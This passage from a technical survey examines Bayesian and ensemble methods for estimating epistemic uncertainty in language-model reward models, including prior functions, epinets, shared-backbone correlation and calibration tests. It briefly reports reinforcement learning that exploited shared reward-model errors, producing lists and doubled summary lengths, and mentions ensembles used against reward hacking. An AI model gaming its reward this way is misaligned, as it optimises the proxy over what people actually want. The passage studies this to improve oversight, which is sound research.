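Osband and colleagues tested this on reinforcement learning tasks with rare rewards. In one, the program crosses a grid and earns a reward only if it moves right at every step, although each move right carries a small penalty. Without an incentive to explore, the program needs twice as many attempts for each additional step. They compared ensembles of 20 networks on grids of up to 60 steps, and only the version with prior functions succeeded on the large ones. Anchoring the weights failed there, even though the two methods are equivalent for linear models. They suggest this is because a network has far more weights than outputs,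 so a penalty on weights controls its predictions poorly.

The exact result doesn't hold for deep reward models. Preference labels are choices, so one can't add Gaussian noise to them, and the usual substitute, bootstrapping, has no effect on ten unanimous labels. A deep $f_k$ also generalises in ways nobody specified, so on an unfamiliar answer it may cancel part of $p_k$ or add to it. The remaining disagreement depends on the scale of $p_k$, which the developer chooses. Osband and colleagues call the linear case a sanity check and leave open which prior functions are appropriate.

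*The Neural Testbed* (2021), a benchmark with artificial data, found that prior functions were crucial to an ensemble's performance, but it drew them from the same process that generated the data. Nobody knows that process for human preferences. A prior function for a reward model must also vary between answers to the same prompt, because any part that depends only on the prompt cancels out when one answer's reward is subtracted from the other's.

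### Is an ordinary ensemble Bayesian?

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues present their method as a non-Bayesian alternative. Bayesian averaging assumes that one setting of the parameters is right and concentrates on it as evidence accumulates. An ensemble combines models, which can work better if no single setting is right.

*Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020) argues that ensembles are a good way to do Bayesian averaging. Separate training runs reach different basins of the loss, so a few runs can approximate the posterior average better than a Gaussian that covers one basin in detail. *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020) adds that an accurate average doesn't require true posterior samples.

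The objection to ensembles is that nothing ensures that their members are distributed according to the posterior. *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (2021) describes an ensemble as a set of point masses at local peaks of the posterior, which leaves out the width of each peak. Adding members doesn't help, because every new one also lands on a peak. *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian* (2021) adds terms to the training so that the members sample the posterior. But *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), a review of the dispute, reports that ensembles with such guarantees have not beaten ordinary ones.

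According to *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025), a deep ensemble is equivalent to a Bayesian neural network whose prior is learned from the training data. The prior is chosen to maximise the marginal likelihood, as the prior precision is in Laplace-LoRA. If the prior can be any distribution, this puts all its probability on the parameter settings that fit the training data best. These settings all have the same likelihood, so updating on the data leaves the prior unchanged, and an equal mixture of best-fitting ensemble members is a valid posterior.

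However, a prior learned this way rules out every setting that fits even slightly worse than the best one. Suppose a one-weight model has four labels, three for one answer and one for the other. The learned prior is a single point at a reward difference of 1.10, with no uncertainty, whereas the Laplace approximation under a standard Gaussian prior gives a standard deviation of 0.72. Losing this uncertainty may do little harm to an averaged prediction, but it matters when choosing queries, because mutual information depends entirely on the spread.

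### What ten members cost on a 7-billion-parameter backbone

The compute and memory needed for an ensemble of language models depend on how much of the network each member copies. Copying all the weights requires the most. In a LoRA ensemble, the members share the frozen backbone, and each has its own adapters and reward head. The option that requires the least is to share the backbone's features too, so that each member is only a small network on top of them.

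Here is a rough estimate for ten members:

| | Full copies | LoRA adapters | Small heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainable parameters | 70 billion | 84 million | 5.4 million |
| Storage | 140 GB | 14.2 GB | 14.0 GB |
| Memory to train one member | 112 GB | 14.1 GB | under 0.1 GB, once the features are stored |
| Training compute, in forward passes over the data | 30 | 20 | about 1 |
| Backbone passes to score a new answer | 10 | 10 | 1 |

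The estimate assumes 2 bytes per stored weight and 16 bytes per trained weight, which covers its gradient and optimiser state. It leaves out memory for intermediate values, which can be large for full copies and adapters. The adapters have rank 16, as in *RewardUQ*, on two matrices of width 4,096 in each of 32 layers. The heads have two hidden layers of 128 units. Members train one after another, each for a single pass through the data. For full copies, a backward pass takes twice as much compute as a forward pass. For adapters, it takes about the same amount as a forward pass, since the frozen weights need no gradients.

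LoRA saves a lot of memory but little computation, because each ensemble member changes the backbone's internal values and so needs its own pass. Scoring 10,000 unlabelled comparisons, which contain 20,000 answers, takes 200,000 passes with ten adapters, and another 200,000 after every retraining. Heads need only 20,000 passes in total, because the features never change and can be reused after retraining.

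*RewardUQ* trained ensembles of 20 heads or 8 LoRA adapters, and used the adapters only on backbones of up to 4 billion parameters to limit computation. On general-purpose backbones, the heads did worse than the adapters on a score combining accuracy and confidence. The heads improved significantly on backbones that other developers had already fine-tuned as reward models on about 26 million preference pairs. Using such a backbone is a sensible way to get better features, but all 20 heads inherit any errors it learned. Ensemble members that share a backbone also tend to agree too much, whether or not it was fine-tuned this way.

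Anchoring is also less effective for adapters than for heads. An adapter's matrix $B$ starts at zero, so a penalty that pulls the weights towards their starting values pulls every ensemble member towards the same unmodified backbone. Only the random reward heads then keep the members different from one another.

### The epinet

An epistemic neural network takes a random number or vector $z$, called the index, as an additional input. Each value of $z$ makes the network behave like a different ordinary model. The variation in its predictions as $z$ changes represents epistemic uncertainty. An ensemble is a special case in which $z$ is the member's number. Osband and colleagues introduced this class to allow designs that don't represent a distribution over the original network's weights.

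Their own design, the epinet, is a small network added to an ordinary one. For a reward model with features $\phi$, the score would be

$$r(x,y,z) = \underbrace{\mu(x,y)}_{\text{base model}} + \underbrace{g_\eta(\phi, z)}_{\text{trainable}} + \underbrace{g^P(\phi, z)}_{\text{fixed and random}}$$

The fixed part serves the same purpose as the prior functions above. Each training step draws several values of $z$ and minimises the ordinary loss averaged over them, and the trainable part learns to cancel the fixed part on the training data. Gradients from the epinet don't flow back into the features. The base model runs only once for any number of index values, since only the small network has to run again for each one.

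In the two-feature example, let $z$ consist of two standard Gaussian numbers and let the fixed part be $z_1\phi_1 + z_2\phi_2$. Training on the 40 comparisons cancels most of the first term. The comparisons don't affect the second term, so the reward difference for a pair that differs by one unit in the second feature correctly keeps a standard deviation of 1. As with an ensemble, both answers must be scored with the same $z$, or their shared errors will not cancel.

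Osband and colleagues proved that a linear epinet converges to the exact posterior as the dimension of $z$ grows. The proof requires label noise that depends on $z$, so that each value of $z$ has its own noisy version of the dataset. Their image experiments used the loss without this noise. That should make the uncertainty too small in directions that the data covers, for the same reason as with anchoring alone.

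### What joint predictions reveal

Single labels can't distinguish a point estimate of 0.5 from a posterior that averages to 0.5, but several labels together can. Suppose two people independently judge the same pair of answers, A and B:

| Outcome | Point estimate of 0.5 | Two samples, 0.1 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Both prefer A | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| One prefers A, the other B | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Both prefer B | 0.25 | 0.41 |

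The last column averages the joint probabilities computed within each sample, for example $(0.1^2 + 0.9^2)/2 = 0.41$. If the first person prefers A, the posterior's probability that the second does too rises from 0.5 to 0.82, while the point estimate's stays at 0.5. The joint prediction thus shows how much a label would be expected to change the model's other predictions. The same holds for different but related pairs, such as two that each contain a long wrong answer and a short right one.

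The joint log loss, the negative log probability of all the labels together, can therefore be lower for a good posterior than for a point estimate. If both people prefer A, the loss is 0.89 for the posterior and 1.39 for the point estimate. If they disagree, it is 2.41 for the posterior and 1.39 for the point estimate. Osband and colleagues proved that a model with a nearly perfect loss on single labels can lead to decisions no better than random guessing, whereas a nearly perfect joint loss guarantees nearly optimal decisions.

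An epinet with one hidden layer of 50 units, added to a frozen ImageNet classifier, gave better joint predictions than 100 separately trained networks, even though the whole model had fewer parameters than two of them. Adding the epinet hardly changed the classifier's accuracy on single images. *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (2022) also found that epinets made much better joint predictions than an ensemble when the test images differed from the training data.

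Such a test needs related inputs. Labels on two unrelated comparisons are nearly independent, so multiplying the separate predictions gives about the right joint prediction for any model. With preference data, the test would need several independent labels for each pair, or groups of very similar pairs.

### Saving labels with BERT

*Fine-Tuning Language Models via Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Asghari et al., 2023) tested whether an epinet could reduce the number of labels needed to fine-tune a language model. The model was BERT, which is tiny by current standards at just over 100 million parameters. The data came from the classification tasks in GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, rather than from human preferences.

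At each training step, the program sampled 40 unlabelled examples at random and obtained labels for the 4 on which predictions varied most with the index. The epinet took BERT's final features as input and had two layers of 50 hidden units. Osband and colleagues trained the comparison model on random subsets of 12 different sizes and chose its best settings and stopping point for each size in hindsight, which made it a strong baseline.

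Averaged across tasks, the epinet matched the baseline's full-data performance with about half the labels. Results did not differ noticeably between selecting examples by mutual information and selecting them by variance. An ensemble and dropout also saved many labels but required more computation. The savings came mainly from the choice of examples, since the epinet did much worse with random selection, and on MNLI, the largest task, an epinet trained in the ordinary way was no more accurate than plain BERT.

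On MNLI, selecting examples by total entropy, which does not separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, never reached the full-data baseline with plain BERT's probabilities but beat it with the epinet's. Osband and colleagues attribute this to MNLI's low label noise, which means that uncertain examples are mostly ones the model can still learn from. Preference labels are much noisier, so separating the two kinds of uncertainty should matter more for them, but noise also makes epistemic uncertainty harder to estimate. Even half of MNLI is also far more than a few thousand labels. In a separate test on artificial data with 200 training examples, selection with the epinet also needed fewer labels than random selection.

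Later work has used small networks on top of language-model features for reward modeling, including in query experiments by Dwaracherla and colleagues (2024). *RewardUQ* compares ensembles of heads and adapters, dropout, and a Bayesian linear head, but not the epinet.

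## Why models fine-tuned from one pretrained model agree too much

Gleave and Irving conjecture that fine-tuning an ensemble from one pretrained model involves a trade-off. Staying close to the pretrained model lets fine-tuning work with few labels, but it also makes the ensemble members similar, so their disagreement predicts their errors poorly.

### What a single backbone leaves out

In Bayesian terms, training a head on a frozen backbone amounts to using a prior that puts all its probability on the backbone's features. Adapters and full fine-tuning can change the features, but every model starts from the same ones, and a small dataset usually doesn't change them much.

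A fuller treatment would also put a distribution on the backbone, $B$. The variance of the reward difference $\Delta$ for a pair of answers then has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}[\Delta] = \mathbb{E}_B\big[\mathrm{Var}(\Delta \mid B)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_B\big(\mathbb{E}[\Delta \mid B]\big)$$

An ensemble on one backbone estimates the variance within that backbone but leaves out the variance between backbones. Suppose two backbones are equally plausible. Heads on the first give an average reward difference of 2, heads on the second give an average of −1, and the standard deviation within each is 0.3. The full standard deviation is 1.53. Someone who has only the first backbone sees a predicted preference probability of about 0.88 and a standard deviation of 0.3 in the reward difference. Training a hundred more heads on that backbone only estimates the 0.3 more precisely.

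In the extreme case, the backbone doesn't represent the difference between two responses at all. If two proofs differ by one wrong sign and the backbone gives them identical features, every linear head assigns them the same reward. The heads all predict 0.5 and the mutual information is zero, as it would be if we knew that people found the proofs equally good. A rule that selects comparisons by disagreement would never select this one.

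Pretraining on so much text partly justifies a narrow prior on the backbone's features. But pretraining tests how well the features predict text, and two backbones can predict text equally well while supporting different judgements about which answer is better.

### Gleave and Irving's negative result

Gleave and Irving started every ensemble member from the same language model, a small version of DeepMind's Gopher with 417 million parameters. They gave each member a new random reward head and fine-tuned the whole network. For each member, they weighted every comparison by 2 or 0 with equal probability, so each member trained on about half of the data.

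The pool was the training portion of the Reddit summary comparisons. At each step, the program drew 16 comparisons at random and revealed the human label for one of them, up to a total of 4,096 labels. Gleave and Irving tried four ways of choosing it:

- at random;
- the comparison with a predicted probability closest to 0.5;
- the one on which the members' predicted probabilities had the highest variance;
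- Thompson sampling, which picks a member at random and takes the comparison to which that member gives the highest reward.

None of the other three rules was significantly better than random choice, with 1,024 or 4,096 labels, on Reddit posts or news articles. That includes the variance rule, which is the best test of the ensemble. Gleave and Irving suspect that choosing pairs with predictions near 0.5 mostly finds pairs on which people disagree, whose labels provide little information. Thompson sampling is a reasonable way to find good summaries, but those aren't obviously the most informative ones to label.

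The experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit, though. Even with all the training labels, the 417-million-parameter model agreed with people on only 61.8% of test comparisons, give or take 3 points, so a better choice of 4,096 labels could probably have raised agreement only a little.

To test the uncertainty estimates directly, Gleave and Irving trained a reward model on the full dataset and used it as an oracle. They drew artificial labels from its predicted probabilities, so they knew the right probability for every pair. They then trained ensembles on part of the data and, for each pair, compared the members' disagreement (the variance of their probabilities) with the ensemble's error (the KL divergence between its prediction and the oracle's).

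The rank correlation was 0.25 with 3 members and at most 0.36 with 42, and a correlation of 0.36 accounts for only about 13% of the variance. Larger models did modestly better, and bootstrapping made no significant difference. The average predictions of models trained on the human labels were still well calibrated, which is possible because calibration depends only on the average.

Even a perfect method would have a rank correlation well below 1, because a posterior gives only the standard deviation of the error on a pair. Suppose errors in the reward difference are Gaussian, and the correct standard deviation typically differs from its usual value by a factor of 1.6. Knowing every standard deviation exactly would then give a rank correlation of only about 0.45. So the ensemble's 0.36 may be closer to the best possible result than the 13% suggests, although nobody knows how much the correct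 standard deviation varies in these data.

The oracle test may also make the ensemble look better than it is. If the oracle started from the same language model, its features had the same gaps, so the test missed errors caused by those gaps.

Gleave and Irving acknowledge that they tested only one fairly narrow task, on which random choice may be hard to beat, and a fixed pool, which may contain fewer informative pairs than one could write on purpose. They also tried only ensembles, and suggest from the trend that thousands of members might give adequate estimates. That seems optimistic, because three members give a very noisy estimate of a variance and 42 give a good one, and that difference alone could explain the rise from 0.25 to 0.36. Under the assumptions of the calculation above, thousands of members would add only about 0.01.

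They suspect that the ensemble members were too similar because they shared a language model, but this experiment didn't test that. Melo and colleagues instead blame redundancy among the selected comparisons.

### Five pretraining runs instead of one

Testing the suspicion requires several pretrained models that differ only by chance. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained Google's T5 language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes, each time with a different random seed, which determined the starting weights and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each model five times on the same labels, which gave 25 reward models per size.

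The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons of Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation below 1 percentage point. They differed more when Eisenstein and colleagues used them for best-of-n selection. When a reward model with 3 billion parameters chose from 64 summaries, it gave its own selections an average score of 2.88. Models from the same pretraining run gave those selections 2.63, and models from other runs gave them 2.35. Scores from the same pretraining run therefore revealed less than half as much of the overestimate as scores from other runs. With 220 million parameters, they revealed about a quarter as much.

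Ensembles of five showed the same pattern. Here are the percentages of prompts on which a larger T5 reward model preferred the selected answer to an ordinary one, when selection used the members' average score:

| Task and size of reward model | Single model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| Summaries, 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
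| Summaries, 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Dialogue, 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

For summaries, ensembles of separately pretrained models improved on a single model by roughly two and a half times as much as ensembles fine-tuned from one pretrained model. The judge had been trained on the same labels as the models it was judging, so Eisenstein and colleagues repeated the test with PaLM 2, which had not been trained on those labels. Separate pretraining still had an advantage for summaries, but the difference between the two kinds of ensemble was not significant for dialogue.

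This supports Gleave and Irving's suspicion about shared errors. It is weaker evidence that disagreement is a useful measure of uncertainty, because the gains in the table come from averaging. Subtracting the members' standard deviation from the average helped slightly with the smallest models on summaries (73.1% instead of 72.1%). With the largest models, it did slightly worse than the average alone, at 89.5% on summaries and 79.7% in dialogue.

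Some errors were common to all five pretraining runs. When Eisenstein and colleagues used the ensemble as the reward for reinforcement learning, the share of dialogue answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers in the training data. Summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passages copied from the post. People had preferred slightly longer summaries, and every member extrapolated this preference far beyond the lengths it had seen. The backbones all represented length, and the members had learned from the same labels to rely on it in the same way.

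### Why random seeds sometimes matter a great deal

Experiments with BERT seem to contradict all this, because they suggest that an ensemble fine-tuned on little data can be diverse. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues, 2020) reports 2,100 fine-tuning runs of the 340-million-parameter version on four language tasks. Runs on the same task differed only in the order of the data and the starting weights of the final layer, which has 2,048 parameters. The standard deviation of accuracy was 6.9 percentage points on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, with 2,500 training examples, and 0.28 points on a sentiment task with 67,000.

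Many of those runs had failed, however. In *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020) found that the training loss of failed runs stayed near 0.69, the value for random guessing between two labels, because almost no gradient reached the lower layers. With only 1,000 training examples, many more runs failed, but almost none did when training ran for as many steps as on the full dataset, so the cause was too few steps rather than too few examples. Longer training and a corrected optimiser reduced the standard deviation across runs from 4.5 to 2.7 points on RTE and from 3.9 to 0.8 on a paraphrase task.

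A posterior would give a failed run practically no weight. With a loss of 0.69 on each of RTE's 2,491 training examples, the probability it gives the training labels is about $e^{1700}$ times lower than a well-fitted run's. But an ensemble weights both runs equally, so the failed run's disagreement adds noise to the uncertainty estimate. Failed runs are easy to catch by checking each member's training loss.

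Even the remaining 2.7 points may contain little real variation in quality. If every run had an independent 33% chance of an error on each of the 278 development examples, accuracy would have a standard deviation of 2.8 points by chance alone. This is an upper limit, since some examples are easy for every run. Jordan (2023, *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*) trained image classifiers tens of thousands of times and estimated that the variance in their true accuracy was one-twentieth of the variance in their test scores. He also found little true variation in the smaller version of BERT, but a significant amount in the larger version, which Dodge and colleagues and Mosbach and colleagues used.

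Accuracy doesn't measure the disagreement an ensemble needs to estimate uncertainty, because two models can both be right 84% of the time and make their errors on different examples. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, measured this disagreement in 100 copies of the smaller BERT fine-tuned on MNLI, which also asks whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two copies gave different labels on 6.9% of examples, while each was wrong on about 16%.

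Jordan cites earlier findings that independently trained networks disagree about as often as they are wrong. The BERT copies disagreed less often than they were wrong. All 100 copies got the same 526 examples wrong, which is about a third of a typical copy's errors. Some of these examples are probably mislabeled in the dataset, and good models should agree on those, so the shared pretrained model may explain only part of the excess agreement.

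Sentences designed to defeat shortcuts gave a very different result. One type swaps subject and object, so that "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on this type ranged from 0% to 66% across the copies. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work which found that the copies relying on word overlap and the copies using syntax lie in separate basins of the loss. The training data was consistent with both strategies, so the disagreement between copies reflects epistemic uncertainty, like the toy model's uncertainty about length and accuracy.

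The models' disagreement would have been a useful warning on these sentences, but their average prediction would have been unreliable. On the broader group of sentences where word overlap gives the wrong answer, no model scored above 55% and the worst scored 5%. Models fine-tuned from one backbone can therefore learn quite different strategies, but most still learn the same wrong one. MNLI is much larger than a typical preference dataset, so these figures don't show how often models fine-tuned on a few hundred comparisons would share a wrong strategy.

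### Does disagreement shrink as models grow?

Larger networks may disagree less for a reason unrelated to sharing a backbone. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, starts with a case where the effect is certain, an ensemble in which each member is the average of $M$ networks. As $M$ grows, all the averages approach the same value, so the disagreement between them goes to zero however much the individual networks disagree.

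For example, if half of all networks predict 0.1 and half predict 0.9, the mutual information is 0.37 nats, the same as for the two samples in the earlier table. If each member averages 16 such networks, the members' predictions have a standard deviation of only 0.1, and the mutual information between the label and the choice of member is about 0.02 nats. The other 0.35 nats come from disagreement among the networks within each member, which comparing the members' outputs can't reveal.

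Kirsch suggests that a wide network does something similar internally, because its layers average over many units. In his experiments with ensembles of ten small networks trained on handwritten digits, widening the networks lowered their mutual information on both familiar and unfamiliar images, while their accuracy stayed about the same. He also trained masks that select different parts of one wide network, and the ten resulting sub-networks had nearly as much mutual information as ten separately trained networks. He notes that this is consistent with his explanation but doesn't prove it.

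Choosing queries depends on how the inputs are ranked, and lower disagreement does not necessarily make that ranking worse. In the digit experiments, mutual information separated familiar from unfamiliar images slightly better as the networks got wider. But Kirsch cites another study that found a significant deterioration on colour photographs.

The results for reward models don't show a collapse, at least at modest sizes. The correlation Gleave and Irving measured rose slightly between 117 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Eisenstein and colleagues found that models from the same pretraining run detected a larger share of the overestimate at 3 billion parameters than at 220 million. Neither experiment went beyond 3 billion parameters, and Kirsch's main experiments used small networks and image classifiers, so it is uncertain what happens in a backbone with hundreds of billions of parameters.

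### Ways to make the models differ

The most direct remedy is to use several backbones. Gleave and Irving suggest pretraining several smaller models instead of one large one. In the table above, an ensemble of five separately pretrained models with 770 million parameters each reached 85.0% on summaries, about as good at selection as a single model with 3 billion. The ensemble had a similar total number of parameters and also provided an estimate of disagreement.

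A developer who can't afford to pretrain models could combine existing ones from different organisations. These probably differ more than five runs of T5, which shared an architecture and a source of text, though models trained on much of the same internet may still share errors. With four heads on each of five backbones of equal size, scoring an answer takes five backbone passes, compared with ten for ten LoRA adapters on one backbone. But with only five backbones, the estimated standard deviation between them would be off by about a third, even if they were independent draws from a Gaussian. *RewardUQ*'s results also depend on the backbone, but each of its ensembles uses only one.

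Developers can try to make ensemble members that share a backbone differ more. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which LoRA ensembles were more effective against reward hacking than ensembles of linear heads. This is plausible because adapters can change the backbone's features as well as how those features are weighted. Other methods add a term to the training loss that rewards disagreement, but the strength of that term, rather than the data, can then determine the estimated uncertainty.

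This can fail badly in the two-feature example, where no comparison tests the second feature and only a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}w_2^2$ limits its weight. Suppose the developer also subtracts $\frac{\gamma}{2}(w_2 - \bar w_2)^2$ from each member's loss, where $\bar w_2$ is the average across members. Every member's weight is still zero if $\gamma$ is smaller than $\lambda$, and the weights grow without limit if it is larger. Practical methods need a bounded measure of diversity, but the developer still has to choose how strongly to apply it. No diversity term can make linear heads disagree about two answers with identical features.

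Kirsch also chose masks to make the sub-networks diverse while keeping the training loss low. The masks restored the amount of disagreement, but the total uncertainty of the ten sub-networks was less useful for detecting unfamiliar images than the original network's.

Eisenstein and colleagues recommend methods that represent how far an answer lies from the training data, since ensemble members can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. The Laplace approximation for a linear head does this to some extent, because its standard deviation grows with the distance between an answer's features and those of the training data. It could therefore flag a summary twice as long as any in the training data, if the features encode length. It would be less likely to flag an answer written as a list, because about 8% of the training answers were lists and a single one is not unusual. Half of the language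 model's answers are lists, which is unusual, but a developer would notice this only by comparing the answers as a group with the training data.

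## Testing whether the uncertainty estimates are right

Most studies of these methods report calibration, which is useful but can't validate estimates of epistemic uncertainty. A model's accuracy can match its average confidence even if nothing in its output indicates which predictions are wrong.

Suppose a reward model predicts a 0.7 probability that people prefer the first answer for every comparison in a test set. In half of the pairs, 90% of people prefer the first answer, and in the other half people split evenly. The first answer wins 70% of the time overall, so the calibration error is zero, although the prediction is off by 0.2 on every pair. *Clarifying Trust of Materials Property Predictions using Neural Networks* (2023) warns that in materials science, too, average calibration may look promising while individual predictions are badly calibrated.

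Samplawski and colleagues found a more extreme case with their benchmark, *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*. They fine-tuned a 600-million-parameter model on 640 two-option questions from Winogrande. With BLoB, which learns a noise level for each entry of one adapter matrix, the model got 50.1% of the test questions right, so it had learned nothing. Its calibration error was 1.6%, the lowest of the nine methods. Ordinary fine-tuning got 57.4% right, with a calibration error of 40.1%.

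Measured calibration also depends on the kind of label in the test set. If 80% of people prefer the first answer in every pair, a model that predicts 0.8 is exactly right, and its calibration error is zero when measured on labels from one person per pair. If the test set records only the majority vote of three labellers, the first answer wins 90% of the time, and the same model appears to have an error of 0.1. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (2022) calls this a fundamental problem and proposes comparing each prediction with the full distribution of human judgements on that item. This requires several labels per item, which most datasets don't have.

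Calibration also tends to fail where epistemic uncertainty matters most. *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022) found that the calibration of image classifiers got worse as disagreement between models rose, and worse still on images from a different source. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) compared the predicted probabilities of binary classifiers with the long-run frequencies of the labels. The classifiers were reasonably well calibrated for most test points but not in the tails of the data, unless the frequencies there happened to match the algorithm's extrapolation. Two models with conservative estimates also got worse calibration scores in the tails, which shows a flaw in the measure. If the right probability far from the data is 0.95, a model that predicts 0.5 there has an error of 0.45, even though 0.5 is a sensible prediction for a model with no data.

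### A test with two labels per pair

Sorting the pairs by estimated uncertainty doesn't solve the problem if each pair has only one label. Among pairs with a mean prediction of 0.5, half of the labels should go each way, whatever the spread of the posterior. Shuffling the epistemic estimates among these pairs wouldn't change the calibration error or the log-likelihood.

A posterior's joint prediction for two labels does depend on the spread, so two labels per pair make a test possible. If the preference probability has posterior mean $\bar p$ and variance $v$, two independent labellers agree with probability

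$$\bar p^2 + (1-\bar p)^2 + 2v$$

A developer could therefore group pairs by their estimated variance and check whether agreement rises by twice the variance. Checking small variances would require many pairs. At a mean of 0.5, a variance of 0.01 raises agreement only from 50% to 52%, which takes about 2,500 pairs to detect reliably.

### Errors, unfamiliar inputs, more data and decisions

There are four other things that a test can check:

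- whether pairs with more disagreement have larger errors;
- whether disagreement is higher on inputs unlike the training data;
- whether it falls as the training set grows;
- whether decisions that rely on it turn out better.

Measuring the error in a predicted probability requires knowing the right probability, which is why Gleave and Irving used artificial labels from an oracle. With human labels, one can only count how often the predicted winner loses. This happens mostly when the prediction is near 0.5, so a point estimate can do well on such a test without representing any epistemic uncertainty. Tests on unfamiliar inputs have a similar weakness if they measure total entropy, because an ordinary model's predictions may also move towards 0.5 on those inputs.

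In *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty*, Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues (2024) argue that a quantitative score for epistemic uncertainty is questionable because the right amount depends on the prior. They propose instead to require that epistemic uncertainty fall as the training set grows and rise as the model becomes more expressive.

They prove that exact mutual information meets the requirement about data on average. Let $Y$ be the label on a new pair and $Y'$ the next label added to the training set. If labels are independent given the parameters, then

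$$I(Y;\theta) - I(Y;\theta \mid Y') = I(Y;Y') \geq 0$$

so the expected fall in epistemic uncertainty about the new pair equals the information that one label gives about the other. A single label can still raise it. Take two posterior samples at 0.1 and 0.9 with equal weight, where the mutual information is 0.37 nats. After one label for the first answer, the sample at 0.9 has 90% of the weight, and the mutual information falls to 0.15. If the next label on the same pair goes the other way, the weights are equal again and the mutual information is back at 0.37. A fair test therefore has to average over many pairs or many training sets.

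Fellaji and colleagues then tested ensembles, dropout and evidential networks, which predict a distribution over probabilities directly. Average mutual information mostly fell with more data, though there were clear exceptions. It also fell as the networks grew, for every method and every amount of data, although by their criteria it should rise. Kirsch saw the same pattern in wide networks. Fellaji and colleagues attribute these failures to poor approximations of the posterior and propose a training penalty that keeps ensemble members disagreeing where there is no data.

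The requirement about expressiveness is less suitable for reward models. Suppose a pair differs by one unit in each of two features, and the weight on the first feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A small model that leaves out the second feature has a mutual information of 0.09 nats. If a larger model has learned from other comparisons that the weight on the second feature is 5, its prediction for the pair is close to 1 and its mutual information is correctly below 0.01 nats. A larger backbone can also have better features as well as more parameters, so a fall in disagreement as size increases doesn't prove there is a fault.

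### Four methods on reward models

*RewardUQ* directly compares methods of estimating uncertainty in reward models: ensembles of small heads, ensembles of LoRA adapters, dropout with DPO, and a linear head with a Laplace approximation, which it calls a Bayesian linear head. The backbones were general-purpose Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Skywork reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion, which Skywork had fine-tuned from Qwen3. The training sets were UltraFeedback (about 62,000 pairs), a Skywork dataset (77,000) and the Tulu 3 dataset (273,000). The final test was RewardBench, whose comparisons cover chat, safety and reasoning.

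Each method gives an answer a reward $r$ and an uncertainty $u$, which define an interval $r \pm \beta u$. *RewardUQ* counts a prediction as confident if the intervals of the two answers don't overlap. Let $T$ and $F$ be the numbers of right and wrong predictions, and $C_T$ and $C_F$ the numbers of confident ones among them. The ranking score is

$$\frac{C_T}{T + 0.2F} - \frac{C_F}{F + 0.2T}$$

Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 comparisons right, and 400 of its right predictions and 20 of its wrong ones count as confident. Its ranking score is 0.42. A point estimate with the same accuracy scores 0.40, because its intervals have zero width and so all its predictions count as confident. A point estimate that got 900 right would score 0.62. The ranking score thus depends heavily on accuracy, and an accurate model with no uncertainty estimate can beat a less accurate one with a good estimate.

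*RewardUQ* also tests the bounds on the preference probability. Its expected bound calibration error (EBCE) groups the lower bounds into bins and measures how far they exceed the observed frequencies:

$$\text{EBCE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\max\big(\text{mean lower bound in } B_m - \text{observed frequency in } B_m,\ 0\big)$$

Upper bounds need no separate test, because the upper bound for one order of the answers gives the lower bound for the other. Bounds of 0 and 1 on every pair would have zero error, so the measure detects only bounds that are too narrow. *RewardUQ* reports bound errors below 0.01 for two backbones, but this is weak evidence that its uncertainty estimates are right, because its bounds tend to be too wide. Across all runs the errors typically stayed below 0.04, with a sharp spike for the ensemble of heads on the 32-billion-parameter backbone.

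The Bayesian linear head had the highest ranking score in most settings, but the ensemble of heads beat it on UltraFeedback. The choice of backbone mattered more than the choice of method. Backbones that Skywork had already tuned for reward modelling gave higher accuracy and more predictions that were both confident and right, with the largest gains for methods that keep the backbone frozen. Adapters and dropout depended less on the starting features. Larger backbones brought diminishing returns, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence.

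None of this directly tests what happens when comparisons are scarce. A linear head on 4,096 features has about 15 comparisons per weight when trained on 62,000, but only about one for every 8 weights when trained on 500. A tuned backbone should help even more with 500 comparisons, because it leaves the head less to learn, but *RewardUQ* doesn't train on small subsets to test this. It also doesn't test decisions, for example by running reinforcement learning with the resulting rewards.

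### Bayesian methods from 160 to 10,000 examples

*Bayesian Adaptation Gym* varies the amount of data, but its tasks are questions with correct answers rather than preferences. Samplawski and colleagues used rank-8 adapters on Qwen3 backbones and averaged the results over four random seeds.

They first measured how much fine-tuning improved accuracy on each task. On the harder ARC science questions, an 8-billion-parameter model got 91.2% right before fine-tuning and 91.8% after. Much of the earlier evidence for Bayesian adapters comes from tasks like this, where the method does little more than calibrate the backbone's existing predictions. On the small Winogrande set, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 51.1% to 76.0%, which makes it a better test of uncertainty about what the model learns from fine-tuning.

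Winogrande comes in nested training sets of different sizes. Here is the test log-likelihood of the 8-billion-parameter model for each size:

| Method | 160 examples | 640 | 2,558 | 10,234 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | −3.03 | −2.61 | −1.42 | −0.36 |
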